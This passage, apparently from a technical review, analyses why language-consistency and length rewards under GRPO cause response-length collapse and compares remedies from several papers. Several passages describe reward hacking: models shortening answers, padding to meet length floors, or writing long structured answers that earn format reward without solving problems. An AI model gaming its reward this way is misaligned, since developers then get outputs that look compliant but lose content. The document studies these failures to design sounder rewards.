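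Liu, Chen and colleagues give the usual argument for dropping the KL penalty. A learned reward model scores text unreliably when the text is unlike its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy close to familiar text. A rule that checks a final answer doesn't have this weakness. Neither does a script detector, in the narrow sense that it recognises Cyrillic letters in any text. But a clean script indicates a good response only as long as the model keeps trying to answer the question. Once responses become very short, the detector is still accurate, but the reward no longer measures what the developer wants. The argument for dropping the KL penalty therefore doesn't apply to a reward that checks only language.

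At the usual weights, even a KL penalty would do little to stop the shortening. In the simplified model, suppose responses start at an average of 200 tokens and each token has a 0.1% chance of being foreign. Halving the average length raises the expected reward by about 0.15 and produces a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.19 per response. At TRL's old default weight of 0.04, the resulting penalty is less than 0.01.

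The model settles at the length where a further cut would lose as much as it gains. If the objective is the expected reward minus the weighted KL divergence of the whole response, that length is about 20 tokens for a weight of 0.04 and about 73 tokens for 0.2, the weight *Pressure, What Pressure?* used to stabilise training. With no KL penalty, the best response is the shortest one the program allows. These lengths are only a guide, because GRPO applies the KL penalty token by token and divides by the standard deviation, which increases the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty when errors are rare. A real model could also learn to avoid foreign words.

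A collapse can occur even with a KL penalty. In an experiment in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, GRPO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four problems that it could never solve. All the advantages were zero, so only the KL term could change the model, yet the model soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty. The result is odd because a model identical to its reference incurs no KL penalty at any length. The paper's caption also describes a collapse in the minimum response length, so some outputs may have stayed long. The experiment may still be relevant, because most groups in a language run are entirely clean, and the KL term is also the only term left in those groups.

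### GRPO compared with PPO and REINFORCE

No published experiment seems to compare GRPO with PPO or the older, simpler REINFORCE using the same model and language reward. Choo and colleagues tried only GRPO. The claim that GRPO is especially prone to length collapse therefore rests on analysis, which supports only part of it.

The strongest case against GRPO is that, when rewards are combined, dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a small language bonus into the main signal on prompts where all the answers are equally correct. PPO and REINFORCE don't normalise by group in this way. But language was the only reward in the Samsung run, so this can't explain why its responses got shorter.

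When language is the only reward, REINFORCE may behave much like GRPO. One common version compares each response with the average of the others in its group. In the group with one failure in eight, the failure gets an advantage of −2 and each of the other responses gets +0.29. This seven-to-one ratio is the same as in GRPO, and AdamW largely cancels the difference in scale between the two methods.

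Length weighting doesn't clearly distinguish GRPO from PPO either. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide the loss by response length, although PPO's published formula doesn't. If a comparison used one of these implementations, both algorithms would have the same length bias.

The nearest direct comparison of PPO and GRPO is in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, which trained DeepSeek-R1 models with each algorithm on small sets of competition problems. The rewards were for correct answers in a required format. Under both algorithms, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. The paper favors PPO for developers who want short responses, because GRPO stops learning once every answer in a group is correct. After PPO training on eight problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response over four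 benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%.

Their analysis of PPO also applies to a language reward. They find that when $\lambda$ is below 1, PPO favours shorter responses if the final reward is positive and longer ones if it is negative. With a reward of +1 for clean text, at least 95% of the models' responses in the Samsung experiment would have earned a positive reward from the start. PPO might therefore have shortened them too, although the effect should fade as the value function learns to predict the +1.

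A fair test would train Llama-3.1-8B on the Samsung prompts with GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE, using the same reward, KL weight and length weighting. If responses shrank equally under each, the reward would be the cause. A second set of runs with an added correctness reward would show whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the shrinkage worse.

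## What explicit length penalties show about collapse

Nobody seems to have run that test with a language reward, but researchers have studied a similar case, explicit length penalties, in detail. Many developers use these penalties to stop reasoning models from writing thousands of unnecessary tokens, and the training runs often collapse too.

When errors are rare, a per-response language reward acts much like a length penalty, because each extra word lowers the average reward by about $2h$, where $h$ is the chance that a word is in the wrong language. If one word in a thousand is in the wrong language, the penalty is 0.002 per word. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested an explicit penalty of 0.3 times the response's length divided by a cap of 8,192 tokens, or less than 0.00004 per token. If a word counts as one token, the language reward's implicit penalty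 is more than 50 times as large.

The comparison is limited because an explicit length penalty applies to every response, whereas a language reward penalizes a long response only if it contains an error. A model can also reduce a language penalty by making fewer errors, because $2h$ shrinks along with $h$, but it can reduce a length penalty only by writing less. However, nearly all the experiments with explicit length penalties also reward correct answers, which gives the model a reason to keep writing that was absent from the Samsung run.

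### A sweep of very small penalties

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems. They used TRL's version of GRPO with groups of 16 for 1,200 steps and changed only the reward between runs. Their list of training settings has no KL weight. In the main comparison, the reward has a bonus for short correct answers and a separate length term for wrong ones:

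$$
r=c+0.3\,c\,f(\ell)-b\,(1-c)\,f(\ell)
$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $f$ is a function of length. Responses in the right format earn another point. The paper calls the weight $b$ β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

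| Step | $b=0$, one seed | $b=0$, another seed | $b=0.01$ | $b=0.05$ | $b=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
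| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Even when the weight on wrong answers was only $b=0.01$, a thirtieth of the weight on correct answers, accuracy fell to 65.8% and response length to 901 tokens. Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length signal on wrong answers leads to collapse, and that giving a bonus only to correct answers removes this cause, though training can still collapse by chance.

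The table supports the first claim only weakly. The run with $b=0.01$ shortened at almost the same pace as the $b=0$ run that collapsed, and the run with the largest weight collapsed last. Four of the five runs collapsed, and if $b$ made no difference, the one that didn't would still have been a $b=0$ run 40% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also compare a wider set of rewards. All eight with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six without. These counts total 14, but the paper describes 11 configurations, so the counts must include something else, perhaps extra seeds. The eight also include GRPO-LEAD, even though it gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. It still fell to 55.8% accuracy and 1,005 tokens.

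The surviving $b=0$ run also lost accuracy. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, it scored 33.2%, down from the original model's 55.3%. The run with the open penalty of 0.3 on all answers, which Lee and colleagues count as a collapse, scored 32.5%.

### Where the theory fails

Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every answer in a group is wrong, only length separates their rewards, and the paper includes a proof that the advantages then grow without limit as the lengths converge. The proof uses a group of two, where this can't happen. If the two rewards differ by $d$, each is $d/2$ from the mean and the standard deviation is also $d/2$, so

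$$
A=\pm\frac{d/2}{d/2}=\pm1 .
$$

The proposition itself gives this value. The proof wrongly lets the standard deviation of the lengths shrink to zero while their difference stays fixed, but in a group of two the standard deviation is half the difference. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$.

A tiny difference in length can produce a full-size update. In a group of two wrong answers, lengths of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens give advantages of +1 and −1, just as lengths of 1,000 and 5,000 do. The weight $b$ cancels out, so in such groups a very small penalty can have as much effect as a large one. The small constant that programs add to the standard deviation reduces this effect. If the constant is 0.0001 and $b$ is 0.01, a gap of ten tokens gives advantages of about ±0.06.

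Groups of 16 wrong answers are also rare. Lee and colleagues calculate that they make up 2.8% of groups on problems the model solves 20% of the time. Groups of 16 correct answers make up 44% on problems it solves 95% of the time. In those groups, the bonus for short correct answers is the only signal, and it is magnified in the same way. The bonus also has a far larger effect than $b$ in mixed groups. When 70% of answers are correct, an extra 1,000 tokens lowers a correct answer's advantage by about 0.07, while $b=0.01$ changes a wrong answer's advantage by about 0.002.

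A more basic problem is that the penalty formula for these runs, as printed, favours longer wrong answers, while the theory assumes a penalty of $-b\ell$, which favours shorter ones. Both the main text and the appendix give $f(\ell)=1-\ell/L$, with $L$ the cap of 8,192 tokens. With $b=0.01$, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then scores −0.0088 and one of 5,000 tokens scores −0.0039. Either the printed formula has the wrong sign or these runs collapsed even though the penalty favoured longer wrong answers.

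ReCut, another collapsed method, has a printed reward of 1/length for correct answers and −1/length for wrong ones, so it also favours longer wrong answers. Of the collapsed methods whose formulas the appendix lists, only the open penalty on all answers works as the theory assumes, but all of them give shorter correct answers a higher reward. A fixed reward for brevity is therefore a simpler explanation of the collapse than a penalty on wrong answers.

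A yes-or-no penalty can favour shorter responses just as a graded one can, because GRPO compares the scores of sampled responses. Lee and colleagues argue that yes-or-no penalties are immune to collapse because a reward that jumps at a threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but GRPO doesn't use that slope. A penalty for exceeding a fixed length does stop favouring shorter responses once every response is under the limit. The Samsung language reward was a yes-or-no score with no such limit, because a response of any length can contain a foreign word.

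### Dropping every optional word

A length penalty can take full effect without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) left out this division in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* because it would inflate small differences in length among equally correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most events could be described correctly with either a shorter or a longer wording, such as "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote".

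A correct, well-formed sentence earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each token. Clark and colleagues tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, each with and without a KL penalty and with three random seeds. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to leave out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time at every positive $\lambda$. It also did so in similar phrases that were not in the training data, such as "sure the door was locked", though only one of four less similar constructions changed. With neither penalty, the share of short versions ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed, so a single run can settle on either version by chance when the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

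The model lost the whole reward if it left out part of the event, so the sentences stayed correct and it removed only what the correctness check didn't require.

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, Clark and colleagues show that the best policy satisfies

$$
\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}+\frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta},
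$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of tokens saved. They used $\beta=0.04$. If the original model chose each version half the time and the short one saves one token, the best policy picks the short one 56% of the time at $\lambda=0.01$, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1. Without a KL penalty there is no such balance, and only the length of training limits the shift.

The same formula shows how a language reward differs from a length penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With a reward of +1 for clean responses, −1 for confused ones, and $\beta=0.04$, this almost eliminates the confused responses and leaves the clean ones in their original proportions. Suppose responses of 100 and 300 words were equally common and each word had a one in a thousand chance of being foreign. The best policy would then write 100 words 55% of the time and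 300 words 45% of the time, so the average length would fall only slightly, from 200 words to 190.

The earlier estimate of about 20 tokens, at the same KL weight, was for a model that could change only the length of its responses. A model that can also learn which words to avoid doesn't have to collapse. If it does collapse under a KL penalty, it probably learned to shorten its responses before it learned to avoid those words.

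### Penalties that wait for correct answers

Several groups have tried to shorten reasoning without collapse by penalising length only when the model is doing well. In Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, and a correct one earns

$$
r=1-0.2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\bar\ell_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{correct}}}\right),
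$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and $\bar\ell_{\text{correct}}$ and $s_{\text{correct}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths. A correct answer of average length earns 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85.

Applying a length penalty to every group made Qwen3-8B collapse. Early in the run, responses had shrunk to 55% of their original length, and average accuracy over five tests was 81.9%, the same as before training. By the end, responses were at 10% of their original length and accuracy had fallen to 68.5%. Testing only on easy problems would have missed most of this loss. On GSM8K, accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.6% as responses shrank from 2,370 tokens to 250, while on AIME 2024, a hard competition, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 32.1%.

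Their remedy, GRPO-λ, changes which problems get the penalty:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of the 128 problems in a batch.
2. The program ranks the problems by their share of correct answers.
3. The top 20%, about 26 problems, get the length penalty. The rest get a plain 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

After the same number of steps as the collapsed run, responses were 53% of their original length and accuracy was 83.4%. Accuracy stayed stable for at least 100 steps, whereas with the ordinary penalty it started to fall after 40. Dai and colleagues also noticed that overly easy training problems make the reasoning collapse quickly.

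Dividing by the spread of the lengths may make this worse. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* points out that correct answers to an easy problem tend to have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens can count as a large deviation. In its tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a nearly identical penalty gave 76.0% and 60.5% accuracy on MATH500 at two penalty weights, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. Accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 didn't suffer. When asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees, one model trained with the penalty wrote a single line of working and got the answer wrong.

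*Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) delays the penalty as well as restricting it. Its "lazy" penalty applies only to correct answers that exceed the shortest correct one by more than a set number of tokens (200 in the logic-puzzle experiment), and only while the batch's accuracy is within a small margin of its best so far (five percentage points in that experiment). With these settings, if three correct answers have 400, 550 and 900 tokens, the first two earn the same bonus of 0.5 and the last loses 0.5.

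The allowance also prevents full-size updates for tiny differences in length. If all the answers in a group are correct and within 200 tokens of each other, they score the same and have no effect on the model.

On the logic puzzles, the lazy penalty raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 93%, from 79% with ordinary training, and cut the final model's responses from 2,632 tokens to 535. In three mathematics experiments, it shortened responses during training by 11% to 33% and changed accuracy by −0.1 to +1.7 points. A penalty that was always on but applied only to correct answers lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points in the same three experiments. Yuan and colleagues also tried a penalty from the developers of the Kimi models, which can lower the score of long wrong answers too, and responses collapsed early in training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a collapse with the same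 penalty.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

A fixed length penalty that is safe early in a run may become too strong later. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), accuracy under a fixed penalty fell from about 82% to 74% as responses got shorter. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) instead adjusts the penalty's weight based on the model's accuracy. This cut tokens by more than half with comparable accuracy and avoided the collapse that a fixed weight could cause.

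Lee and colleagues use a similar control in their own method, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward). A wrong answer earns only the point for format, and a correct one earns

$$
r=1+a_t\,\frac{\log\!\big(1+5(1-\ell/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}.
$$

The method has three parts:

1. Length affects the reward only for correct answers.
2. The length budget $B_t$ is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, but never less than 512 tokens.
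3. The weight $a_t$ starts at 0.02. It grows by 2% at each update unless accuracy has fallen by more than two percentage points over 100 steps, in which case it shrinks by 5%. It always stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

If accuracy holds up, the weight can reach its ceiling in about 163 updates, and halving it takes about 14. The logarithm in the printed formula is undefined once a response exceeds 1.2 times the budget, which is only 2% above the average length, so the program must limit it in some way the formula doesn't show.

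After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500, almost the same as at the start, and used 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer. On OlympiadBench, it matched the original 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, but that is only two more problems out of 30. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

ACOER's results are better than those of both fixed-bonus runs, but Lee and colleagues report only one ACOER training run, on one small model. One of the two fixed-bonus runs also kept most of its MATH-500 accuracy, so one good ACOER run can't show that the adaptive parts prevent collapse.

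*SmartThinker* (2026) sets the weight of the length reward separately for each group, so that no correct answer gets a negative advantage. When every answer in a group is correct, the longest one scores below the average, and so gets a negative advantage, unless the lengths are equal or the weight is zero. The rule therefore switches off the length reward in these groups, where it would be the only signal. GRPO-λ does nearly the opposite, penalising length only on the fifth of the batch with the most correct answers.

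### Changing the algorithm instead of the penalty

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that the training algorithm matters more than the penalty's design. They use the simplest penalty, a reward of zero for any response over 4,000 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B's responses became shorter and its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. At the start of training, for about half the problems, all 16 responses ran over the limit and scored zero.

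They made three changes to the algorithm:

1. They divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher than with GRPO at a similar length.
2. They raised the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability in one update. Many of the tokens that the old limit had held back were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning.
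3. As in DAPO, they replaced groups in which all the rewards were equal.

Without the third change, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues think the model had overfit to easy problems it always solved. But groups with equal rewards have advantages of zero, so those problems can't have changed the model directly. They more likely left too few groups to learn from in each batch.

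With all three changes, the average response over five tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on every test. Other length penalties traded off length and accuracy differently under the same algorithm, but none was clearly better than the simple limit. However, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tested the released model and found lower accuracy than the original model on AIME 2024 (49.5%, compared with 52.4%), though higher accuracy on two easier tests.

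### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Most length penalties are subtracted from the reward for quality, so a response can make up for poor content by being short. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* avoids this by multiplying instead. Its method, GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), replaces a reward $R$ with

$$
\hat R=\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},
$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length. With $\alpha=0.33$, the value used for mathematics, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, one half as long earns 0.86 and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so shortening it gains nothing.

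In the same paper's comparison runs, which subtracted a length penalty from the reward, responses shortened rapidly and performance dropped severely at every weight tried. With GR³, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO. GR³ drops groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward, for the same reason that *SmartThinker* turns off its length reward for such groups.

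GR³ is the only one of these remedies with results on open-ended chat, where a reward model scores the responses. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled its responses from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. GR³ reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. For chat, $\alpha$ was only 0.00133, so doubling the length of an average response lowered its reward by 0.13%. Such a small difference could matter because GRPO magnifies it when the responses in a group have nearly equal scores. The chat runs also had a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001.

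### Which remedies suit a language reward

General instructions like those in the Samsung run have no correct answers to check against, so GRPO-λ, the lazy penalty and ACOER can't be applied directly. A developer could instead use a reward model and treat every response above some score as correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tried this with a length penalty on chat. At every threshold, the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO, and its responses became shorter than the original model's. Applying a cut-off to a continuous score therefore seems a poor substitute for checking answers.

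Multiplication carries over more easily because it needs only a content score. Suppose that score ranges from 0 to 1 and a foreign word reduces it by a fifth. A good answer with a content score of 0.9 and a stray foreign word then earns $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, while a clean but nearly empty reply with a content score of 0.1 earns 0.1. Some pressure toward shorter answers remains, because among equally good answers the shorter one is more likely to be clean. The content score must not be negative, because a foreign word would then increase the reward, for example from −1 to −0.8.

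ACOER's adjustable weight could depend on a content score instead of accuracy, but only if the content score is also part of the reward. If language is the only reward, GRPO cancels the weight, so lowering it has no effect.

DLER's batch-wide division doesn't require an answer key either, but it helps mainly when the run also has a content reward. Dropping groups with equal rewards is riskier, because when language is the only reward, it increases the pressure toward short responses.

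Lee and colleagues suggest using the share of groups with equal rewards as a warning sign, but this wouldn't work for a language reward. In their stable runs, the share was below 35%, and in the collapsing ones it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. In the earlier example with 4% of responses confused, the share is about 72% before training has changed anything. Response length is a better warning sign, provided that someone also checks the quality of the responses. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models trained with a length penalty took more shortcuts but also gave more faithful accounts of their reasoning, so a fall in length can have both good and bad effects.

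## Rewards that stop short answers from winning

A language reward usually has no length term that a developer could weaken or switch off. So to stop a model from scoring higher by writing less, the developer has to add a reward that a very short response can't earn, such as credit for a correct answer or for covering the points a user needs.

### Minimum lengths

The simplest addition is a length floor. The threshold reward in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* has one:

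$$
r=r_{\text{correct}}+0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,w\ge 0.5\ \text{and}\ n>10\,]
$$

Here $w$ is the share of words in the target language and $n$ is the number of words, excluding formulas. In the Ukrainian experiment, this reward did about as well as the proportion reward, though it left fewer English words (11.9% versus 16.4%). The comparison doesn't cover response length, and both rewards also gave 1 for a correct answer, so it is weak evidence that the floor had any effect.

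A ten-word minimum excludes only fragments, and a model can meet it by padding. A 100-word solution in English followed by 100 words of Ukrainian filler would earn the full 0.5.

A higher floor on a stricter reward has a different weakness. If Choo and colleagues had given −1 to every response of 100 words or fewer, the best policy would be to write 101 words whatever the question, because shorter responses are more likely to be clean. That is too short for a long explanation and too long for a one-word answer.

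The length floor also has to be in place from the start of training. If every response in a group is already below it, they all get the same score, so the advantages are zero and the reward doesn't push the model to write more.

The best evidence on floors comes from a reward for factual accuracy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a response 1 if a judge model found no unsupported sentence in it and 0 otherwise. This is the Samsung reward with unsupported sentences in place of foreign words. In early GRPO runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, responses shortened sharply within a few steps. Their training setup gives a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge. This floor ruled out near-empty answers, but the trained model still averaged only 8.6 factual sentences per answer, down from 19.4.

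A length floor can also adjust to each prompt. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), a paper on models that process images as well as text, penalises a wrong answer if it is shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group. Response length had been falling steadily while the accuracy reward rose, but it stabilised after this change. Correct answers can still get shorter under this rule, which lowers the floor, and a group with no correct answer has no floor.

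*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) instead adds a bonus for correct answers whose length is far from the mean. With the bonus, responses averaged 1,500 to 2,500 tokens, and without it they fell to around 1,000. The bonus can also reward unusually short correct answers, so it doesn't guarantee that responses will grow.

### Paying for language only when the answer is correct

Correctness gating removes the language reward from wrong answers. Dobler and colleagues used it in their Apple study of August 2026, with the reward

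$$
r=c\,(1+0.5f+0.5l),
$$

where $c$, $f$ and $l$ are 1 if the answer is correct, the format is right and the reasoning is in the rewarded language, and 0 otherwise. A short, clean, wrong answer earns nothing.

They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters in 11 languages. Each run lasted 500 steps, with eight responses to each of 64 prompts per step. They used no KL penalty and didn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language used it in 94.9% of their responses to test prompts in their training language.

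That figure covers only combinations where the untrained model already reasoned in the language at least 2.5% of the time. At 2.5%, about 18% of groups of eight responses contain at least one in the language. Gating makes the language reward rarer, because the response must also be correct. If half the responses are correct regardless of language, only about 10% of groups contain one that earns the reward.

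Gating reduces the gain from brevity most where the model often fails. Suppose a full-length response is correct 30% of the time and clean 80% of the time, and that a shorter version would always be clean. If the developer simply adds a language reward of 0.5, the shorter version gains 0.1 on average, so shortening pays unless it costs at least 10 points of accuracy. With gating, and leaving out the format reward, the two versions earn

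$$
0.3\,(1+0.5\times0.8)=0.42\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.5\,p_{\text{short}},
$$

where $p_{\text{short}}$ is the accuracy of the shorter version. Shortening now pays only if accuracy stays above 28%, a loss of less than two points. If the full-length response were correct 90% of the time, the limit would be six points.

The model therefore still has some incentive to be brief, particularly on easy problems. If it can get the right answer without showing its working, a bare answer earns the full reward and is less likely to contain a foreign word. Gating also provides no language signal on problems the model never solves, and it requires a way to check answers.

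Gating may not have prevented a length collapse in the Apple study, because the collapse in its preliminary runs may not have involved shortening. Dobler and colleagues evaluate the trained models on accuracy and language, and their detailed appendix tables cover accuracy, so readers can look for shortening only indirectly.

Shorter reasoning could explain one pattern in those results. In runs that rewarded reasoning in English, Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 points on easy mathematics problems in its training language but lost 14.1 points on hard ones. Qwen3-4B gained 1.0 and lost 15.7. The pattern was similar in Dai and colleagues' length collapse, where scores changed little on school arithmetic but fell a lot on competition problems. But training on English prompts avoided most of the loss, and Dobler and colleagues relate the loss to the way models forget skills when trained in other languages.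 Plotting response length would help distinguish these explanations.

### Making correctness worth much more than language

A developer can also leave the language reward ungated but make it small. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Making Qwen3 Think in Korean with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the reward

$$
r=r_{\text{correct}}+0.2\,(r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{lang}}+r_{\text{long}}).
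$$

The first three terms are normally 1 or 0. The last term is 0 up to 8,192 tokens and increasingly negative beyond that, so it gives no bonus for brevity. Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 30,000 Korean examples.

In the first run, the model began to write very long, heavily structured answers that earned the format reward without solving the problem. Its 12 responses to each prompt also became more alike. The accuracy reward rose at first, then fell to near zero by about step 220, so the run failed even though responses had not become too short.

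In the second run, Lee and colleagues kept the same settings but had a larger external model check each answer. Training was stable for about 1,000 steps. The accuracy reward rose from about 0.55 to 0.85, and the average response length stayed between 1,500 and 2,000 tokens.

The judge was instructed to start from a score of 1 and deduct points for flaws. A response not entirely in Korean scored 0, and one with a wrong final answer could score at most 0.4. The judge also deducted points if a reader couldn't follow the final solution without the preceding reasoning. This rule penalised solutions that were too short to understand, which may have helped keep the length steady.

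Lee and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the KL penalty. They write in one place that they kept it to hold the model close to its starting point, and in another that they set its weight to 0 and didn't need to raise it. If the second account is right, the stable length didn't depend on a KL penalty.

This was an easy test for the language reward because the earlier fine-tuning had already taught the model to reason in Korean, and it scored 0.98 to 1.0 on that reward throughout. Making every response clean could have raised the total reward by at most $0.2\times0.02=0.004$, so shortening responses would have increased the total only if it lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

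The language check was also looser than described. Lee and colleagues write that any unintended English reduces the language score to 0, but their code removes formulas and program code, then assigns a single language to the remaining text. A long Korean response with one English word would almost certainly pass. This reduces the advantage of short answers, but the reward also does little to discourage stray words.

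With the same weights, shortening responses could raise the reward more if the check were stricter and the model made more errors. If shortening raised the share of clean responses from 80% to 100%, it would add 0.04 to the average reward, enough to offset a four-point loss of accuracy.

### Keeping responses near a reference length

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* penalises responses outside a band of acceptable lengths. The researchers train Qwen3-8B to write the next message that a particular person would have written, either to a chatbot or on Reddit. They compare the length of its message with that of the person's real one. If $x$ is the ratio of the two lengths, the penalty is

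$$
p=\min\Big\{\lambda_{\text{short}}\max\Big(\frac{a-x}{a},0\Big)+\lambda_{\text{long}}\max\Big(\frac{x-b}{b},0\Big),\ p_{\text{cap}}\Big\}.
$$

There is no penalty for ratios between $a$ and $b$. The table gives the settings and the penalties they produce at three lengths.

| | Reddit | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Band without penalty, $a$ to $b$ | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Weight on short messages | 0.45 | 0.40 |
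| Weight on long messages | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Largest penalty | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Penalty at 5% of the real length | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Penalty at half the real length | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Penalty at twice the real length | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The penalty has a higher weight for short messages than for long ones. In chat, a message half the real length still gets a slightly smaller penalty than one twice the real length, because it is only just outside the band. On Reddit, the penalty reaches its cap at about 36% of the real length, so shortening a message further doesn't increase it.

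These penalties are large enough to matter beside the paper's main reward, which comes from a judge model that scores how human each message seems on a scale from 1 to 7. One point on that scale is worth about 0.17 in reward. In human tests, people picked the trained model's chat messages over the real ones 57% of the time. The main comparisons vary the judge's reward, so they don't measure what the band contributed.

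A band could work for general instructions if each prompt had a suitable reference length. A developer without reference answers could use the untrained model's average response length for each prompt. That would preserve the original length, including any padding.

The band still doesn't measure content. A model can reach the required length with repetition or polite phrases, which are easy to write without errors. Its answers would then get worse while staying the same length, and a plot of response length would not show the decline.

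### Paying for content in factual answers

Researchers who train models to avoid false statements face nearly the same problem as Choo and colleagues. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding only factual precision (the share of claims that are true) made responses much shorter and less detailed. A response with one true claim has the same precision as a response with fifty claims that are all true, and it is far easier to write.

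A model can raise its factual precision by dropping the claims it is least sure of. A proportion reward for language is different, because it doesn't favour short responses if every word carries the same risk of a language switch. But a model might learn to avoid topics or technical terms that tend to trigger a switch, and then a proportion reward would also discourage useful content.

Chen and colleagues added a reward for detail and another for relevance:

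$$
r=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]
$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. A malformed response gets −1. The 1 added to $T$ prevents division by zero, but it also slightly favours longer answers. A single true claim scores 0.5 on the first term, while fifty true claims score 0.98.

The detail term encourages the model to include less certain claims. Suppose a response has ten claims, all true. Under the first term alone, adding an eleventh raises the expected reward only if that claim is at least 91% likely to be true. With $\lambda=0.1$, the threshold falls to about 82%.

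A model rewarded for detail can list true facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues' model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then writing at length about immigration law. The relevance term addresses this by having a language model compare each response with one from a reference model. With all three terms, factual precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and responses contained 23% more factual statements.

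The same team guarded against shortening when it trained with DPO. Responses with fewer false claims tended to be shorter, so the team used only pairs of responses whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. A GRPO run could do something similar by comparing each response only with others of similar length, though it would need larger groups.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar detail reward and then replaced it with a checklist for each prompt. Two language models wrote lists of required and optional points, and a third merged them. If a response covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points, its coverage score is

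$$
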